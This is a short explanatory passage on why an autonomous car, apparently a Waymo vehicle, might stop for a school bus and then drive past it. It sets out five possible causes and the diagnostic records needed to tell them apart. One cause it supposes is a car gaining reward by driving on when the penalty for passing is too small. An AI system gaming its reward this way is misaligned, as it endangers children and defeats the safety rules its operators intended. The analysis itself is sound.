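A car might stop for a school bus and then drive past it for several reasons. Its cameras may have lost sight of the stop arm. Its software may contain the right rule but stop applying it too early. The car may have learned from human drivers who pass buses, or a person assisting it remotely may have given the wrong instruction. The penalty for passing may also have been too small compared with the penalty for waiting. All five cases look the same on video, though only the last is a fault in how the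 penalties were weighted.

Each cause needs a different remedy, such as better cameras for a car that can't detect the stop arm or a heavier penalty for one that gains reward by driving on. To tell the causes apart, an investigator would need the car's record of what it had detected, which manoeuvres it considered and how it scored each one. Even Ludwick's statement doesn't establish the mechanism, because Waymo could have made its cars more assertive by changing a reward, loosening a filter or choosing different training examples.
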